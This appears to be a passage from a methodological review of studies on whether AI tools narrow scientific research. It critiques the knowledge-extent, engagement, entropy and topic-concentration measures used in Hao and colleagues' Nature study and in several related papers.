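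Diversity indices also respond weakly to the growth of a single topic. Suppose a discipline has 1,000 equally common topics and one of them, generative AI, grows tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% of all papers, at the expense of the rest. Entropy falls only from 6.91 to 6.89, or by 0.2%.

The study period also makes an effect hard to detect. Because of publication delay, only 2024 is likely to show much of one. COVID-19 drew many researchers to one subject in 2020 and 2021, and if research became more varied as the pandemic faded, this could have hidden a narrowing caused by AI. The study therefore makes a dramatic reorganisation by 2024 unlikely, but does not rule out a moderate one.

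The increase in generative AI's share of papers within prominent topics doesn't show that research on generative AI displaced other work. A topic might grow from 1,000 papers, 10 of them on generative AI, to 1,200 papers, 120 of them on generative AI. The generative AI share rises from 1% to 10%, but the number of other papers also rises, from 990 to 1,080.

### Do AI papers cover less ground?

In a 2026 *Nature* study, Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers. The 41.3 million papers cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to early 2025. They left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study the use of AI in science, not research that develops AI.

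They identified AI papers in four steps:

1. They collected papers from eight AI journals and conferences as positive examples and a random 1% of the remaining papers as negative ones.
2. They trained two versions of BERT, a language model, to tell these groups apart, one from titles and one from abstracts.
3. They used the result to find more venues that publish mostly AI papers, then trained the models again on 31,311 positive and 231,258 negative examples.
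4. They averaged the two models' outputs to label every paper.

This flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Twelve experts then checked 1,320 papers, with three experts reading each one. Against their labels, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1.)

The study gives separate scores for three eras of AI, but a purely random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten AI papers, too few for those scores. The sample therefore probably included extra AI papers. If so, recall may be lower in the full collection than in the sample, as in the earlier example of a test sample that inflated recall.

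To compare breadth, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each science. An embedding model called SPECTER 2.0 turned each title and abstract into a point with 768 coordinates. For each batch, they averaged the points to find the centre, **c**, and calculated

knowledge extent = largest distance from **c** to any paper in the batch.

They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the medians. The knowledge extent of AI papers was 4.63% smaller overall, and it was smaller in all six sciences and in over 70% of their more than 200 subfields.

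Knowledge extent depends on the farthest paper in each batch, so a few faulty abstracts like those Kim and colleagues found in OpenAlex could affect it. A cookie notice in place of an abstract could land far from any real research, and the classifier would be unlikely to label it as AI. Such records would make non-AI papers look broader. But AI papers also had lower entropy in all six sciences, so faulty abstracts probably don't explain the whole difference.

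The two groups also come from different periods. The share of AI papers grew between 11-fold (in geology) and 52-fold (in biology) from 1980 to 2025, so most AI papers are recent, while the other papers are spread over more decades, during which research changed. Hao and colleagues don't describe matching the groups by year in the main comparison. However, AI papers also covered a narrower range of topics among papers published since 2023, so the difference in dates isn't the whole explanation either.

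### What the 4.63% means

If the farthest paper in a typical batch of non-AI papers were 13 units from the centre, the farthest in a batch of AI papers would be about 12.4 units away. These units have no natural meaning, so this difference of about 5% can't be converted into a number of missing topics.

The 4.63% figure is a difference between two groups of papers, not a decline over time. The study's abstract can be read as describing a decline: "AI adoption shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economics paper on AI and innovation, repeats it as "the volume of studied topics has narrowed by 4.63%". "Volume" is also misleading, because knowledge extent is a length. For an ordinary sphere, a radius 4.63% shorter would mean a volume about 13% smaller.

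A small, narrow group of papers also has little effect on the whole. A random batch of 1,000 papers from the full collection would contain seven or eight AI papers, and replacing them with other papers would rarely change the batch's knowledge extent. AI papers make up a larger share of recent papers, so their effect there could be greater. But AI papers would narrow science as a whole only if they replaced papers on a wider range of questions, and the study doesn't test whether they did.

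The paper does offer a possible reason for the difference. AI was more common in topics where titles and abstracts often contained words such as "data" and "dataset". The correlation was 0.24 for papers from before 2015, 0.36 for those from 2015 to 2022, and 0.43 for later papers. AI use was almost unrelated to how well cited or well funded a topic was. If AI works best where data are plentiful, scientists who want to use it have a reason to choose those topics. But part of the correlation may arise because AI papers themselves often mention datasets. Hao and colleagues don't say that they excluded AI papers when measuring how much data a topic has.

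### Shared vocabulary

AI papers on different subjects may look alike because they describe similar methods. For example, the Jensen–Shannon distance between two texts is 0 if they use the same words equally often and 1 if they share no words, so shared terms for methods can lower it.

Suppose one abstract consists of the words "tuberculosis", "lung", "cough" and "patient", and another of "galaxy", "star", "dust" and "telescope". The distance between them is 1. If both abstracts also include "neural" and "network", they share a third of their words, and the distance falls to the square root of 2/3, or about 0.82, even though their subjects are as different as before.

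*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found a similar effect in real papers. It measured Jensen–Shannon distances between papers before and after the arrival of large language models. When it compared the papers' technical terms, topic diversity seemed to fall in the health and life sciences, especially after 2022. But many biomedical papers contain standard publishing statements. Filtering out 105 stock phrases removed much of the decline and brought the trend closer to the nearly flat trends in physics and mathematics.

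Shared methods could bring papers closer together in SPECTER 2.0, even though it doesn't simply count words. Its developers trained it partly on citations, and papers that use the same AI method often cite the same sources. Hao and colleagues' classifier also selects papers because their wording resembles that of papers in AI venues, and any group chosen for similar wording will tend to look narrower than a random group.

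Hao and colleagues ran several checks, but none of them removes the vocabulary of AI:

- They sorted topics into ten tiers by factors such as funding and the amount of data available, and found that AI papers covered less ground within every tier. But AI papers share methods in every tier too.
- They changed how they measured distance and reduced the number of dimensions. Both checks use the same embeddings, which already reflect any shared vocabulary.
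- They repeated the analysis on papers that also appear in Web of Science. This addresses the quality of the data, not the wording of the papers.
- They found that non-AI papers cite AI papers more often than other AI papers do, and concluded that the two groups choose similar topics. But with over 99% of papers in the non-AI group, one would expect most citations to come from that group anyway.

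Results by subfield provide some evidence against the objection that shared vocabulary explains the whole difference. If it did, AI papers should look narrower in almost every subfield, but in up to 30% they don't. Vocabulary could still account for much of the average difference, which is only 4.63%.

A more direct test would be to delete the sentences about methods from every abstract and measure the distances again. Another would be to compare AI papers with papers that share a different method, such as mass spectrometry. If the knowledge extent of those papers was also about 5% smaller than that of a random group, the result would have little to do with AI. Hao and colleagues compared AI with another technology when they studied citations, by selecting papers with "nano" in the title, but they report no such comparison for knowledge extent. There appears to be no published criticism of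 the measure.

### Papers that cite the same work

The study's other main result concerns what happens after a paper comes out. For each paper, Hao and colleagues took all the later papers that cite it and counted how often these cite one another. If *n* papers cite the original and there are *k* citations among them,

follow-on engagement = *k* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

If five papers cite the same paper, there are ten possible citation links among them, so three citations would give an engagement of 30%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers than for other papers. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many researchers cite a popular paper without building on each other's work.

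But engagement also tends to fall as a paper attracts more citations. Suppose each paper in the group citing it also cites two others in that group on average. A group of 10 then has 20 of 45 possible links, or 44%, while a group of 20 has 40 of 190, or 21%. The study finds that AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, but doesn't describe an adjustment for group size. The difference in group size could account for some or all of the 22%.

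The study also reports that some papers that cite the same work but not each other are extremely similar, which might mean that researchers are unknowingly duplicating work. The closest of these pairs were 76.51% closer together than the closest pairs in which one paper cites the other. But the sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation between them, and the smallest distance in a larger sample tends to be smaller even if the papers are no more alike on average.

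Papers that cite an AI paper cover a 3.46% wider range of topics on average than papers that cite a non-AI paper, which is some evidence against narrowing. AI work may therefore cover fewer topics while researchers apply its results to a wider range of problems.

### What changed after 2022

Hao and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with the 4.8 million papers published since 2023. AI papers again covered a narrower range of topics and had lower engagement, though the researchers warn that these results may be less significant and call them a starting point. All of these papers were published after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison doesn't show whether the release changed the difference between AI papers and others.

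The classifier also doesn't separate generative AI from other AI. It counts a 2024 paper that uses an older kind of neural network as AI, but probably not a paper whose author got the idea from a chatbot. After ChatGPT's release, the AI share in the study at first kept growing at its earlier pace, then grew markedly faster in all six sciences. This delay is consistent with scientists adopting the new tools gradually and their papers then going through peer review.

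*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) examines generative AI more directly by comparing ideas from AI research agents, which carry out research tasks with little supervision, with human-written papers from the same areas. The AI ideas scored 0.554 for breadth, 7.5% lower than the human papers' 0.599. They were narrower in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. Part of the difference could come from a shared writing style, since a few AI systems wrote all the ideas while many people wrote the papers. The narrower ideas would affect published research only to the extent that scientists use them.

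### Concentration in a few topics

Castro-Torres and colleagues counted papers in each of OpenAlex's predefined topics. In most fields, the five most common topics accounted for about 20 percentage points more of the papers that use AI methods than of other papers. This share hardly differed between papers that use other methods and papers that use none. Papers that use AI methods also had lower standardised entropy, meaning they were spread less evenly across topics.

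The gap was smaller in computer science, education, and agricultural and biological sciences, and to a lesser extent in nursing, but AI papers were more concentrated in those fields too.

Small groups of papers look concentrated on a few topics even when they are spread evenly. If 20 papers cover 20 different topics, the top five topics contain 25% of the papers. In a large group spread evenly over 100 topics, the top five would contain only 5%. This bias should be worst in fields with few AI papers, but education and agricultural sciences, where AI methods are rare, have some of the smaller gaps, so the bias is unlikely to explain the general pattern.

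The topic labels are a more serious problem. OpenAlex assigns them based partly on a paper's text, so it could put two medical papers that use AI to study different diseases under an AI topic, but put similar papers that don't use AI under the diseases they study. The AI papers would then look more concentrated even if they covered the same range of diseases.

Castro-Torres and colleagues also found little sign that AI has displaced older methods. Between a third and a half of papers that use AI also report linear models, such as logistic regression, compared with about a quarter of papers that use only other methods.

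Their comparison combines about two decades of papers, so it can't show whether concentration changed after ChatGPT. Zheng and colleagues looked at each year separately, using publications by the mostly biomedical scientists in their sample. The Gini index for topics fell in major fields after 2022, meaning that papers were spread more evenly across topics. The scientists' own work also became more varied. The entropy of the fields they published in rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.71 in 2025, roughly like going from 1.7 equally common fields to 2.0.

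The pandemic could explain part of the fall in the Gini index, because medical research had been unusually concentrated on COVID-19. The index also includes only the 3,731 topics that appeared every year, so it would not capture the most extreme form of displacement, in which researchers abandon a topic completely.

### Which results conflict?

| Study | What it compares | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
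| Hao and colleagues | AI papers and other papers | Knowledge extent | AI papers cover 4.63% less ground |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | AI papers and other papers | Share of papers in top five topics | About 20 points higher for AI papers |
| Xu and colleagues | Years, 2020–2024 | Topic diversity | No significant change |
| Zheng and colleagues | Years before and after 2022 | Gini index for topics | Less concentrated after 2022 |
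| *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* | Years before and after language models | Distance between papers | Little change after filtering |
| Nee and colleagues | Actual breadth and earlier trend | Distance between a paper's own topics | No systematic break |

The studies that compare AI papers with other papers all find that AI papers are narrower. This doesn't contradict the studies that compare years. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers spread evenly over four topics, which gives it an entropy of 1.39. The next year it publishes the same 100 papers plus 10 on a new AI topic. The AI papers are as narrow as possible because they all share one topic, yet the field's entropy rises to 1.56 and no topic has lost a paper.

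The breadth of individual papers is a separate question, because a field can cover more topics even if each paper remains narrow. Nee and colleagues also checked whether papers cited a narrower range of work after 2022 in subfields that already had more AI research. The estimated difference was close to zero (0.0047, interval from −0.0127 to 0.0220).

The title of Hao and colleagues' paper says that AI tools "contract science's focus". As a claim about change over time, this conflicts with the studies that compare years. None of them found a clear narrowing of research as a whole, and in biomedicine Zheng and colleagues found the opposite.

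Xu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues also differ on whether topic variety changed. Xu and colleagues' data end in 2024, while Zheng and colleagues have another year of data and concentrate on biomedicine, so a modest increase in variety could be detectable only in the second study.

The disagreement about biomedicine is harder to settle. Zheng and colleagues found papers spreading more evenly over topics, while *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* found that papers in the health and life sciences had become more alike, at least before filtering out stock phrases. Both could be true if biomedical authors covered more topics while using more of the same standard wording.
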